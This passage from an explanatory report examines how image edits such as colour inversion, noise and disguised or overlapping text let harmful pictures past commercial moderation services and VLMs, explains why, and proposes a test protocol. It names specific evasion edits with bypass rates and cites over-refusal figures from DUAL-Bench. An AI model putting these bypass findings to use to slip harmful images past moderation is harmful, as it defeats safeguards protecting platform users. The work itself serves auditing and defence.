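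With separate rules for each product type, GPT-4o chose at least one correct label for 58.5% of the images and exactly the right set for 27.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.8% and 23.4% on the same measures. When the researchers merged overlapping rules into a single list, GPT-4o's scores rose to 64.1% and 58.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that clear rules matter more than short prompts. They may well be right, but merging labels also leaves fewer ways to be wrong, so an exact match becomes easier even if the model reasons no better.

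The text items test judgment without requiring models to read words from pixels. With the merged rules, the best language model, GPT-4.1, chose at least one correct label for about 59% of the texts, while the best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so for about 70% of the images. This suggests that judging is hard enough by itself to cause many of the errors, though it doesn't show that images are easier, because the items differ. The researchers also found product images in which models misread or missed obscured words, so some errors do come from reading. A "thinking" mode, which lets a model reason at length before answering, changed the scores of three Qwen3 language models by less than 1.5 points either way under the separate rules.

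EVADE's scores can't show what share of violations the models missed, because a wrong answer may be a missed violation, a false alarm or a choice of the wrong rule.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the others in the 2025 studies, and nobody appears to have published SmuggleBench results for the new models. But several tests from autumn 2026 measure only how well models read text, and the new models still do very badly when that text is disguised.

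The most relevant benchmark is SquintBench, described in *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It was built from 1,076 images in a working moderation pipeline. Most are profile photos, with web addresses, contact details or slogans worked into the picture. Transcriptions are scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit for nearly correct ones. Six people scored 98.6, while Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3.

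On HC-Bench, a set of generated illusions that *SemVink* introduced in 2025, GPT-6 Astra scored 1.8 out of 100 and the other two models scored 5.4 each. More than a year of progress has therefore made little difference to this weakness.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 300 images that each contain two overlapping texts. Ten people read the fainter text correctly 96.3% of the time. No model exceeded 1%, even when the prompt explained that a second text was there. The models did read the fainter text 94% to 100% of the time on much smaller copies of the images, where the sharper text disappears. So they can recognise the letters, but the sharper text interferes when it is visible. All the texts were harmless and in one visual style.

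Models may have improved more at judging the text they read. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, asked models factual questions about text in an image, then asked again with the model's own transcript in place of the image. On questions where Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the answer correctly, it scored 10.7 points lower from the image than from the transcript. The gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and zero for Gemini 4, though these two models answered only 90 questions. A moderation system could transcribe the image first, then judge the transcript separately. Nobody seems to have tested this on disguised harmful text, and it wouldn't help when the transcript is empty.

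### Hard cases and ordinary uploads

None of this means that GPT-5 would miss 98.6% of the harmful pictures on a real platform. If a share $d$ of harmful uploads contains disguised text, the overall miss rate is

$$m = d\,m_{\text{disguised}} + (1-d)\,m_{\text{other}}$$

SmuggleBench estimates only how often models miss disguised harmful uploads. The overall miss rate also depends on the share of harmful uploads that are disguised, which none of these studies measures. For example, a model that misses 98.6% of disguised harmful uploads and 10% of the others would miss about 11% overall if 1% were disguised, and about 37% if 30% were.

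Even as an estimate of $m_{\text{disguised}}$, the figure depends on which disguises the researchers chose and how many images of each they included. The way they selected images can also raise it. Peng and colleagues set out to collect real failures, which partly explains the low scores on SquintBench. Pictures that circulate online have often passed some moderation already, and those that a model caught are less likely to end up in a benchmark.

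Results on less selective test sets are much better. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.87 on Hateful Memes for the best moderation model it compared. Models have to read each meme's caption and judge it together with the image, but the captions are in plain type. Models can still miss harmful text in plain type. In a small test by the developers of a child-safety product, *KidsNanny* (2026), 25 images were unsafe mainly because of their text. LlavaGuard caught 14 of them and ShieldGemma 2 caught 21, while the developers' own system, which has a separate text-reading step, caught all 25.

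A platform could estimate $d$ by having people review a random sample of uploads, including those that its moderation service passed. It would need to repeat the review, because disguised text will become more common if uploaders notice that it works.

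## Why can a change that people ignore move a model's decision?

Researchers outside OpenAI, Amazon and Google cannot inspect those companies' moderation models to see why inverting an image's colours changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", but they can experiment on open image models. They change the training pictures, remove one kind of visual information or reword the prompt, and measure how the answers change. These experiments have established several causes of fragility in open models. Researchers can only infer from a commercial service's outputs whether the same causes operate there.

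### Texture, shape and fine detail

During training, a network adjusts its weights to predict the labels of pictures, and it will use any feature that helps. If every elephant in those pictures has grey, wrinkled skin, the network can label elephants by their skin without learning their outline. A moderation model might likewise learn that large areas of smooth skin predict nudity. It would then do well on ordinary photographs but fail when an edit changed the look of the skin and left the body's shape intact.

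In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. They made 1,280 pictures in which the two conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and had ten people and four networks sort them into 16 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, and between 17% and 43% for the other three.

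The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. It followed shape 81% of the time. The two networks differed only in their training images, so the first network's preference for texture came from those images. The new network was also more accurate under almost every distortion the team tried, including types of noise that were not in its training data.

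The exception was blur, which hurt the new network more than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network learned to rely on sharp edges because the paintings contained a lot of fine detail. Detail can be described by its spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across a picture. Fur, film grain and crisp outlines have high frequencies, while a soft shadow has low ones. A network can therefore recognise things by their shape and still depend on detail that blur removes.

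A network can recognize what is in many photographs from fine detail alone. The same paper describes one that can't relate distant parts of a picture because it processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

Current VLMs may show the same dependence. *VLM-RobustBench* includes an edit called glass blur, which jumbles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does. Its mildest setting lowered scores on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the picture, by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Stronger settings, which smooth the picture more, did less harm. Jumbled fine detail may therefore disturb these models more than missing detail does, although the benchmark was not designed to isolate the effect of frequency.

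### People and networks on the same pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the 2018 conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the conflicting pictures also included colour and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

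Their own test removed one cue at a time. They cut each of 800 photographs, from 16 categories, into squares and shuffled the squares. A coarse grid breaks up the overall shape, and a finer one breaks up small parts too. They also smoothed surfaces while keeping the edges, and converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the edited photographs. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

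| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Smoothed surfaces | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy under the fine shuffle. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like the basic ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shapes, meaning parts of an object rather than its whole outline.

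The two studies agree more than a reader would expect from their titles. In both, standard networks depended heavily on small-scale information that people did not need, and better training greatly reduced that dependence without changing the networks' design.

CLIP, whose features several moderation classifiers use, came close to human performance in every column, so the gap between people and networks is not fixed. However, the test conditions favored the networks. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so few were borderline. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing. Someone looking at an upload has no time limit and would probably do better.

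The test also left out noise and colour inversion. No one seems to have compared people with current VLMs on noisy or colour-inverted photographs, so the best recent comparisons use hidden and overlapping text, where people did far better than the models.

#### Which cues would a moderation model use?

The answer probably depends on the harm a model is meant to detect. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on three kinds of image. The models trained on everyday photographs relied mostly on local shape. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, and removing texture did so on aerial and satellite images. A blood detector might plausibly resemble the medical models and a weapon detector the everyday ones, but the experiment did not test moderation.

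Burgert and colleagues use two edits to suppress colour, greyscale and a channel swap, and the July 2026 audit includes both. Neither edit got more than 4.2% of flagged pornographic photographs past any of the three services, so none of the services can depend heavily on colour to detect pornography. The audit's blur results are harder to interpret because blur removes several cues at once. Burgert and colleagues found that a moderate Gaussian blur left about 35% of the texture information and 66% of the shape information.

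### Invariance has to be learned

A decision is invariant to an edit if the edit never changes it, so that $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every picture $x$. Ordinary training does not require this. It only lowers the average error on the $N$ training pictures:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

An edited copy $T(x_i)$ affects this average only if someone adds it to the collection. Otherwise, the network's answer to the copy depends on how well its learned weights happen to generalize to it.

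Designers build in some invariance, but it is limited. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so when an object moves, the network's responses move with it. To save computation, the network then discards some responses, often every second one. Suppose one row of responses is 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, where the 9 marks an edge. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 9, 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and the same rule gives 0, 0, 0, which loses the edge.

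This is aliasing inside the network. Averaging neighbouring responses before discarding any reduces the problem, and later layers usually have plenty of other evidence, but the design doesn't guarantee the same answer for both pictures. Vision transformers have a similar weakness, because shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Lin and colleagues found a related instability in recent VLMs when pictures differed in size by a single pixel.

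#### Why inversion may be harder than other colour edits

Inversion replaces each pixel value $x_j$ with $255 - x_j$. A first-layer feature with weights $w_j$ then becomes

$$\sum_j w_j\,(255 - x_j) = 255\sum_j w_j - \sum_j w_j x_j$$

An edge detector should give no response to a blank wall, so its weights add up to roughly zero. Its response to a photographic negative is therefore roughly its response to the original image with the sign reversed. Many networks set negative responses to zero. In these networks, a "light above dark" detector that responded strongly to the top of an arm in the original gives no response there in the photographic negative, and a "dark above light" detector responds instead.

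A person still sees the outline of the arm, but the network gives the same answer only if its later layers have learned to treat the two detectors alike. Training on ordinary photographs does little to produce this for whole scenes, because few of them show people with inverted colors, such as white pupils and black teeth.

The results fit this account. Greyscale and channel swaps mostly preserve which side of an edge is lighter, and they did less harm than inversion in both the audit and VLM-RobustBench. The benchmark also includes solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels. Even the mildest version, which affects only the brightest pixels, lowered the models' MMBench scores by 5.6 points, more than greyscale did.

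The arithmetic is certain for any edge detector of this kind, but sign reversal is a guess at why 44% of inverted pornographic photographs got past Amazon's service. Inversion also changes every hue and turns dark pictures bright, and an outsider can't separate these effects without testing edits that produce only one of them at a time.

### What the training pictures cover

If edited pictures are in the training data, the network has to learn to classify them. Stimberg and colleagues tested how far this learning extends to other edits. They trained several ResNet-50 networks, each on clean photographs plus one kind of edit, then tested each network on the three kinds it had not seen. The networks became more robust to edits that resembled the one in their training data. Training on text overlays considerably improved accuracy under the coloured pattern, and training on perspective changes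 slightly improved accuracy on the angled composite.

The researchers added edits to the training set one at a time. Accuracy on the held-back edits jumped when they added a helpful edit, rather than rising steadily with the number of edits. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier experiments, in which networks trained on particular distortions generally did not become robust to others.

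This suggests another way to interpret the results with repainted photographs. Repainting removed texture as a clue, but it also exposed the network to tens of thousands of painting styles. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the network's use of shape. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which this kind of training may have improved robustness whether or not the network relied more on shape. They also cite evidence that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network performs on new kinds of image. The training pictures clearly caused the gain, but what the network learned from them is less clear.

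#### Why CLIP resists some edits

CLIP's near-human results have at least three possible explanations. Its training pictures may have been more varied, there were more of them, or their captions may have directed the network towards the subject of a picture and away from its surface. In the shuffling experiment, CLIP beat an ordinary vision transformer of the same size, 76% to 64% under the fine shuffle. But the two networks differed in both their training pictures and their use of captions, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

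*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some evidence that language matters. When texture and shape conflicted in variants of TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, its language-guided models relied less on texture and more on shape than standard models did. Burgert and colleagues criticise this type of test, and a preference for shape is not the same as robustness to noise or inversion.

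On Google's obfuscation benchmark, CLIP performed relatively well on a realistic composite but not on artificial patterns. This fits the idea that training data coverage matters.

The coverage explanation is harder to apply to commercial services because their training data is secret. JPEG files and black-and-white photographs are common online, while negatives are rare, which fits the damage that inversion does. But photographs with swapped colour channels are rare too, and swapping the channels got pornographic images past OpenAI's and Google's services even less often than converting them to greyscale did. Perhaps the developers varied the colours at random during training, as many do, or perhaps colour matters little for recognising nudity. Without knowing what was in the training data, one can make the explanation fit almost any result.

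### Scores near the threshold

The causes described so far explain why an edit changes a score. Whether the decision changes also depends on how far the score was from the threshold. Suppose a service flags pictures that score 0.5 or higher, and an edit lowers every score by 0.1. A picture that scored 0.55 drops to 0.45 and passes, while one that scored 0.95 drops to 0.85 and stays flagged.

If $F(s)$ is the share of pictures that score below $s$, $t$ is the threshold and $d$ is the drop, then

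$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{F(t+d) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

If 5 of 100 flagged pictures score between 0.5 and 0.6, the edit has a bypass rate of 5%. If 40 of them do, the same edit has a bypass rate of 40% on the same model.

Real edits don't lower every score equally. Many classifiers compute an internal value $z$ that has no upper or lower limit and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

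A score of 0.55 corresponds to a $z$ of 0.2, and a score of 0.95 to a $z$ of 2.9. An edit has to lower $z$ about fifteen times as much to flip a picture that scores 0.95 as one that scores 0.55. In a classifier of this kind, a high score gives more protection than the distance between 0.95 and 0.5 suggests.

This is why decisions should flip more often for borderline pictures and for categories that a model has learned poorly, such as those with few or inconsistently labelled training examples. In those categories, the model separates harmful pictures from harmless ones less cleanly, so more of its flags are only just above the threshold.

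VLM-RobustBench offers some indirect support, although its questions are multiple-choice and have no threshold. Mild edits to MMBench pictures changed 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, roughly as expected if such edits mostly change close decisions in either direction. Strong edits mostly made answers worse, changing 6.3% from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right.

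#### Do the audit's results fit?

Before editing, omni-moderation flagged most of the pornographic photographs but only a minority of the UnsafeBench pictures and the memes. These shares allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference in bypass rates might come from closeness to the threshold. The estimate rests on the assumptions that the internal values for each dataset follow a bell curve of the same width, positioned to match the observed share of flags, and that each edit lowers every value by the same amount. The size of each edit's drop can then be calculated from its bypass rate on pornography and used to predict its bypass rates on the other two datasets. The observed rates come from Alecci and colleagues.

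| Edit | UnsafeBench, predicted | UnsafeBench, observed | Memes, predicted | Memes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 41% | 35% | 49% | 21% |
| Greyscale | 25% | 16% | 31% | 14% |
| Channel swap | 9% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

For inversion and greyscale, closeness to the threshold would more than account for the higher rates outside pornography, so we need not suppose that the model is especially bad at recognising violence in an inverted image. But the channel swap's rate on UnsafeBench is nearly twice the prediction, which suggests that natural colours help omni-moderation recognise some of those pictures.

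The memes fit the calculation poorly. Omni-moderation flagged the smallest share of them, so its decisions on them should have flipped most often, but under all three edits they flipped less often than its decisions on the UnsafeBench pictures. The calculation's assumptions are crude, and a dataset that mixes obvious harm with harmless pictures won't follow a single bell curve. The calculation shows only that closeness to the threshold could explain much of the pattern.

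The evidence on individual categories is also mixed. If poorly learned categories flip more, a related model's accuracy should roughly predict which categories flip most. On UnsafeBench, OpenAI's older GPT-4V was most accurate on sexual content, less accurate on violence and least accurate on self-harm. Omni-moderation's self-harm decisions did flip most often, as expected, but its violence decisions, which should have come second, flipped least at most similarity limits. This is a weak test because GPT-4V is a different model.

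### Can a language model recover what the encoder lost?

In a typical VLM, the language model $g$ receives no pixels, only the prompt $q$ and the features $E(x)$ that the vision encoder has computed from the picture $x$:

$$\text{answer} = g\big(E(x),\,q\big)$$

If an edited picture of violence and a harmless picture produced identical features, even a very capable language model would have to give the same answer for both. In practice, the features are rarely identical, and those of the edited picture may still contain some information about the violence. If they do, a better prompt or a better language model can help.

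Lin and colleagues found that a more specific prompt corrected over half of the errors they examined. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of a prompt can make a VLM rely more on texture or more on shape, without significantly affecting its accuracy. With neutral prompts, the models often behaved much as they did when asked about shape. A language model can therefore influence which of the cues kept by the encoder decides the answer, but it can't restore a cue that the encoder has removed.

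More reasoning doesn't seem to help with damaged pictures. VLM-RobustBench tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL with direct answers, with prompted step-by-step reasoning, and in "thinking" versions trained to reason at length. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and the average drop, in percentage points, across all 133 combinations of edit and strength. The drops for direct answers are calculated from other figures in the paper.

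| | MMBench | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4 / 1.9 | 31.5 / −0.5 |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9 / 2.5 | 32.1 / 1.3 |
| 4B, thinking | 89.3 / 1.8 | 43.5 / 2.5 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2 / 2.5 | 35.2 / 0.5 |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6 / 3.2 | 42.0 / 3.1 |
| 8B, thinking | 91.1 / 3.0 | 50.0 / 3.8 |

On MMBench, the smaller thinking model lost about as much accuracy as the direct one, and the larger thinking model lost slightly more. On the exam questions, the thinking versions were far more accurate on clean pictures but also lost more accuracy when the pictures were damaged. One likely reason is that they made better use of the pictures and so had more accuracy to lose. The thinking models are trained separately and their outputs are partly random, so small differences in the table may mean little.

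A language model can also seem robust to a damaged picture because it can guess the answer from the text. Inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but by only 1.4 on the exam questions, which models can often answer without the picture. A moderator that receives an image and a general instruction to judge whether it is safe has much less to guess from, so good results on such exam questions are weak evidence of its robustness.

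It is also unclear how much of GPT-4o's language ability omni-moderation uses. A developer can build a classifier on a network like GPT-4o that computes harm scores directly from the network's internal features, without writing any reasoning first.

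## How should the robustness of moderation be tested?

Anyone testing a commercial moderation service has to send it images and observe its decisions. It is hard to show that an edit caused a decision to change. An edited image may also pass because the service was wrong to flag the original, because its answers vary between requests, because the edit destroyed the picture, or because the provider replaced the model during the test. A platform or auditor could rule out these explanations with the following protocol.

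1. Collect lawful images, both harmful and harmless, that resemble the platform's uploads.
2. Have people label them under the policy that the platform enforces.
3. Choose the edits, strengths and decision threshold in advance, and keep some edits secret from whoever trains or tunes the system.
4. Send every unedited image several times.
5. Send edited copies of all the images, harmless ones included, mixed at random with unedited ones.
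6. Ask people who haven't seen the originals what the edited pictures show.
7. Store each full response with its scores, date and model version.
8. Report results for each edit and strength, the worst case across edits, and the false positive rate.

### Choosing the images

A random sample of uploads contains few harmful pictures, so a tester should collect extra ones for each harm category and weight the results afterwards. The bypass rate depends only on flagged images, so those are the ones to count when planning the sample. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $e$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs about

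$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

flagged images. A margin of 5 percentage points takes 385 in the least favourable case, $p = 0.5$. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged only 23% of the UnsafeBench pictures in the July 2026 audit, so getting 385 flags at that rate would take about 1,650 pictures, and a separate estimate for self-harm would need 385 flags of its own.

Public datasets are convenient but may make a service look better than it is. OpenAI trained omni-moderation partly on publicly available material from the internet, which could include pictures from well-known benchmarks. Testing with recent uploads avoids most of this problem, but the platform needs a legal basis for using its customers' pictures this way.

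### The service's own flags or human labels

Alecci and colleagues selected images based on each service's first answer. The alternative is to select images that people labelled harmful. A hypothetical test of 1,000 images shows how the two methods differ.

| Human label | Images | Flagged before the edit | Flagged before, passed after | Passed before, flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 400 | 100 | 10 |
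| Harmless | 500 | 50 | 30 | 45 |

Of the 450 images the service flagged before editing, 130 got through afterward, a bypass rate of 28.9%. But 30 of those 130 were harmless images flagged by mistake, so the edit corrected an error. Measuring bypass from the service's own flags also leaves out the 100 harmful images that it missed from the start.

Measured against human labels, the service missed 100 of 500 harmful images before the edit (20%) and 190 afterwards (38%). The 38% is what matters to the platform's users, but the edit caused only part of it. Labelling errors can also inflate both miss rates. If the policy actually allowed 25 of the 500 "harmful" images and the service rightly passed them both before and after the edit, they would add 5 percentage points to each rate.

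The cleanest measure of the edit's effect uses only images that people labelled harmful and the service flagged. Here that gives 100 out of 400, or 25%. A tester with human labels can report all of these figures without extra work, and should, because a buyer needs to know both the 20% and the 25%.

### Repeated queries of unchanged images

If a moderation system's answers vary, testing edits on images selected because it flagged them once can inflate the bypass rate. Suppose the system always flags 340 harmful images and flags each of another 100, which are close to the threshold, 60% of the time. The first round flags 400 images, 60 of them borderline. If the same 400 were sent again unedited, about 24 of the borderline images would get through, giving a "bypass rate" of 6% without any edits.

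The tester should therefore report the bypass rate for unedited images alongside the rates for edited images. It also helps to test a copy of each image that the editing software has opened and saved without deliberate changes, since saving can recompress the file.

Older evidence suggests that random variation was tiny. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) sent the same pictures to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's general labelling services over 11 months, about every eight days in the main runs. When the top label stayed the same, its confidence often changed, but by about a hundred-thousandth at most. A moderator built on a newer model may vary more than those labelling services did in 2018 and 2019.

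### Checking that people still recognise the picture

Testing several strengths of each edit shows whether a service fails gradually or suddenly, but the strongest versions may leave nothing to recognise. The audit limited strength with MS-SSIM, the score of similarity to the original. The arithmetic behind that score explains why it is a poor substitute for a human viewer. Within one small window of the picture, the part of the score that compares contrast and structure is

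$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ measure how much the pixel values vary in the original and the edited window, $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how far they vary together, and $C$ is a constant, usually about 58.5 for ordinary 8-bit images.

Grain with a standard deviation of 20 pixel values gives 58.5 / (400 + 58.5), or 0.13, on a perfectly blank wall, where the original doesn't vary at all. On a patterned curtain with a standard deviation of 40, the same grain gives 0.89. A minimum similarity would therefore allow much stronger noise on a photograph of someone in front of the curtain, even though someone in front of the wall is at least as easy to recognise. MS-SSIM also compares shrunken copies, in which noise partly averages out, so the full score differs less between the two. Inverting the curtain's colours gives −0.96, although its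 pattern is still perfectly visible.

The score can also be too generous, as when blur wipes out a small caption that was the only harmful part. So people have to judge the edited pictures, and they shouldn't see the originals first, because knowing what a picture shows makes it easier to recognise. The set should include edited harmless pictures too, or a viewer could score well by calling everything harmful. Viewers should see each picture at the size the platform displays. If the tester knows the model's input size, a second group could judge copies shrunk to that size, to show whether resizing had already removed the evidence of harm.

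A small sample gives only a loose limit on how many pictures are unrecognisable. If people recognise all of $n$ randomly chosen pictures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the unrecognisable share is about $3/n$, which is 6% for 50 pictures and 1% for 300.

### Average, per-edit and worst-case results

Suppose a tester tries three edits on 1,000 flagged images and each one flips 100 of them, or 10%. The average is 10%, but an uploader who can try all three needs only one to work. If every edit flips the same 100 images, the worst-case rate is still 10%. If each flips a different 100, it is 30%. If the flips are independent, it is

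$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^3 = 0.271$$

or 27.1%. For any set of edits with bypass rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the worst-case rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger). Edits probably overlap more than independence implies, because an image close to the threshold may flip under almost anything.

The per-edit rates that Alecci and colleagues published for omni-moderation on UnsafeBench don't determine how many flagged images would pass under at least one edit. Colour inversion, greyscale and the channel swap let through an average of 22.6% of flagged images. The share that passes under at least one of the three could be anywhere from 34.7% to 67.9%, and would be 54.6% if the edits succeeded independently of one another. For Amazon's service on pornography, the range is only 44.0% to 48.9%, because inversion was much more effective than the other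 two edits. A tester who keeps the decision for each image under each edit can count this share directly.

The worst-case failure rate rises as testers add edits, so two audits can be compared only if they used the same set of edits. More images also pass by chance as the number of requests grows. If each flagged image had an independent 2% chance of passing on each request, 45% would pass at least once in 30 requests. The right baseline for 30 edited versions of an image is therefore the unedited image sent 30 times.

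Results for each edit are still necessary because they show the platform which weakness to fix. An average across edits mostly reflects which edits the tester included, unless the tester weights each edit by how often it occurs in real uploads.

### Harmless images and excessive refusal

The 2026 audit reports no test of edited harmless images, so it can't show whether the service with the lowest bypass rate is better at detecting harmful content in edited images or just more likely to flag any edited image. In the made-up test above, the edit removed 30 false positives but added 45 new ones, raising the false positive rate from 10% to 13%.

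The most informative harmless images are those that resemble prohibited ones, such as beach photographs, medical pictures and stage blood. For *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) went further and built matched pairs of harmful and harmless images. They took 1,200 harmful instructions in 12 categories, wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the dangerous item with an innocent one, and turned both into images of text. They then made five altered versions of each image, using a photographic background, a noisy background, rotation, smaller type and translation, for 14,400 images in all. They asked 18 VLMs to "Describe the image" and used other language models to judge whether each VLM had answered or refused.

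Testing models on pairs of harmful and harmless pictures shows differences that testing on harmful pictures alone would miss. GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout each refused about 70% of the unaltered harmful pictures, but Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7% of the harmless ones and GPT-4.1 only 0.6%.

Most alterations made the models refuse more often. With a noisy background, GPT-4.1's refusals rose from 70% to 82%. Ren and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it oversensitive to noise. That may be so, but these figures are for the harmful pictures, where a moderation tester would count the extra refusals as correct. If the model were oversensitive, refusals would rise similarly for the harmless pictures paired with them.

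DUAL-Bench also isn't a moderation test. Describing a picture of a harmful sentence is arguably a legitimate task, and the researchers acknowledge that their refusal measure overlaps with careful answers that describe the picture and warn about its contents. But a moderation tester could borrow the design by pairing each harmful image with a harmless one of similar lighting, composition and style, and applying the same edits to both.

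### Edits held out from training

If a developer trains a model on the same edits that a test uses, the model may score well only because it has learned those edits, as happened with the training edits in the benchmark by Stimberg and colleagues. The three edits they held out of training were not especially unusual. The angled composite, for example, changes the perspective and places one photograph inside another, and the training set contained both kinds of edit.

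A fair test should therefore hold out whole kinds of edit, as well as new strengths of familiar ones, and keep them private. The benchmark's three held-out edits are in a public download, and only its rules stop developers from training on them. An auditor would do better to make new edits for each round of testing.

Sending secret test images to a provider may reveal them. OpenAI builds its moderation training data partly from "de-identified real-world data", so an auditor should ask whether test requests could become part of that data. Platforms can also spoil their own tests by adjusting a threshold until the results look good and then reporting those results. They should tune the threshold on one set of images and edits and report results on another.

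### Thresholds, versions and silent updates

A bypass rate applies to one model at one threshold. If the tester stores the scores, anyone can use them to recalculate the rate for a different threshold without sending new requests. This is especially useful for omni-moderation, whose overall flag depends on thresholds inside the service. A participant in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, claims that these thresholds are unpublished and not 0.5. If so, changing a threshold could alter every bypass rate based on flags, even if the scores stayed the same.

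The model version is easier to record with some of the three providers than with others. AWS returns a model version number with each Rekognition result. The sample response in OpenAI's *Moderation* gives the model's name as "omni-moderation-latest", which stays the same when OpenAI upgrades the model. The current model also has a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which a tester should request and record if the API accepts it.

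Google gives testers the most opportunity to compare model versions. According to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, the company announced a new SafeSearch model on 19 December 2024, offered it beside the old one for 90 days, then made it the default and kept the old one available for another 90. During those six months, a tester could send the same images to both models. Anyone using the default would have switched to the new model around 19 March 2025 without changing any code. If Human Protocol ran its first test before then, the switch might explain why its picture of a violent encounter was flagged in 2025 but not in 2026.

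Amazon has repeatedly replaced Rekognition's image model. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of Content Moderation for Video* (2022) dates an update that reduced false positives to 5 November 2021. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images and videos* (2023) announced another model in May 2023, effective the same day. In any test that uses the audit's rule for Rekognition, the labels added in February 2024 could make a picture "unsafe" merely by naming something in it that previously had no label.

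Updates like these can overturn published comparisons. The best-documented case concerns text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) studied Perspective API, a commercial service that scores the toxicity of text. Its provider frequently retrains it. When they used a newer version to rescore the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, the models' ranking changed.

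Image services have also changed over time. During the study by Cummaudo and colleagues, one of the three labelling services (they don't say which) changed its top label for 16.2% of 1,650 personal photographs and 5.9% of 5,000 public ones. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) describes confidence changes large enough to cross a decision boundary and warns that they will break software written for a fixed range of scores.

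Testers can send original and edited images in the same session, so that an update is less likely to fall between them. To detect updates, they can also keep a fixed set of representative images and resend it often, as Cummaudo and colleagues recommend to all users of such services. If an update changes 2% of decisions, a random set of 200 images has a 98% chance of including at least one changed decision, compared with 64% for a set of 50. Scores should reveal an update sooner than decisions do, because a score can change without crossing the decision threshold.

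### Legal and practical limits

Only bodies with legal authority to handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM) should use it to measure how often such images bypass moderation. Possessing or sending these images is a crime in most countries, with few or no exceptions for research, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers responsible for complying with the law. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a classifier developed with the child-protection organisation Thorn, converts each picture into numerical features and then permanently deletes the original, but a tester would still have to possess the picture and send it. Testing with adult pornography can't replace these measurements, because a CSAM classifier has to judge age as well as nudity.

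Other harmful images are lawful to hold in many places but unpleasant to look at, and having people check the edited versions means many more viewings. A test with ten edits at three strengths, 300 pictures per combination and three viewers per picture would require 27,000 judgements. Moderation teams can often protect reviewers by blurring pictures or removing colour, but that would spoil a test of whether people recognise edited pictures. Testers can use harmless pictures of similar complexity for most of the test, then confirm the results on a small harmful sample. Viewers should know what they will see, work short shifts and be free to stop.

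The requests can be cheap. Sending 2,000 images in 30 edited versions, plus five unedited repeats of each, takes 70,000 requests per service, or $70 at an illustrative price of $1 per thousand. The cost grows quickly, however, as a test adds datasets, edit strengths and providers. Rate limits can be a bigger obstacle than price. At one request per second, 70,000 requests take more than 19 hours, and the longer a test runs, the more likely the service is to be updated before it finishes.

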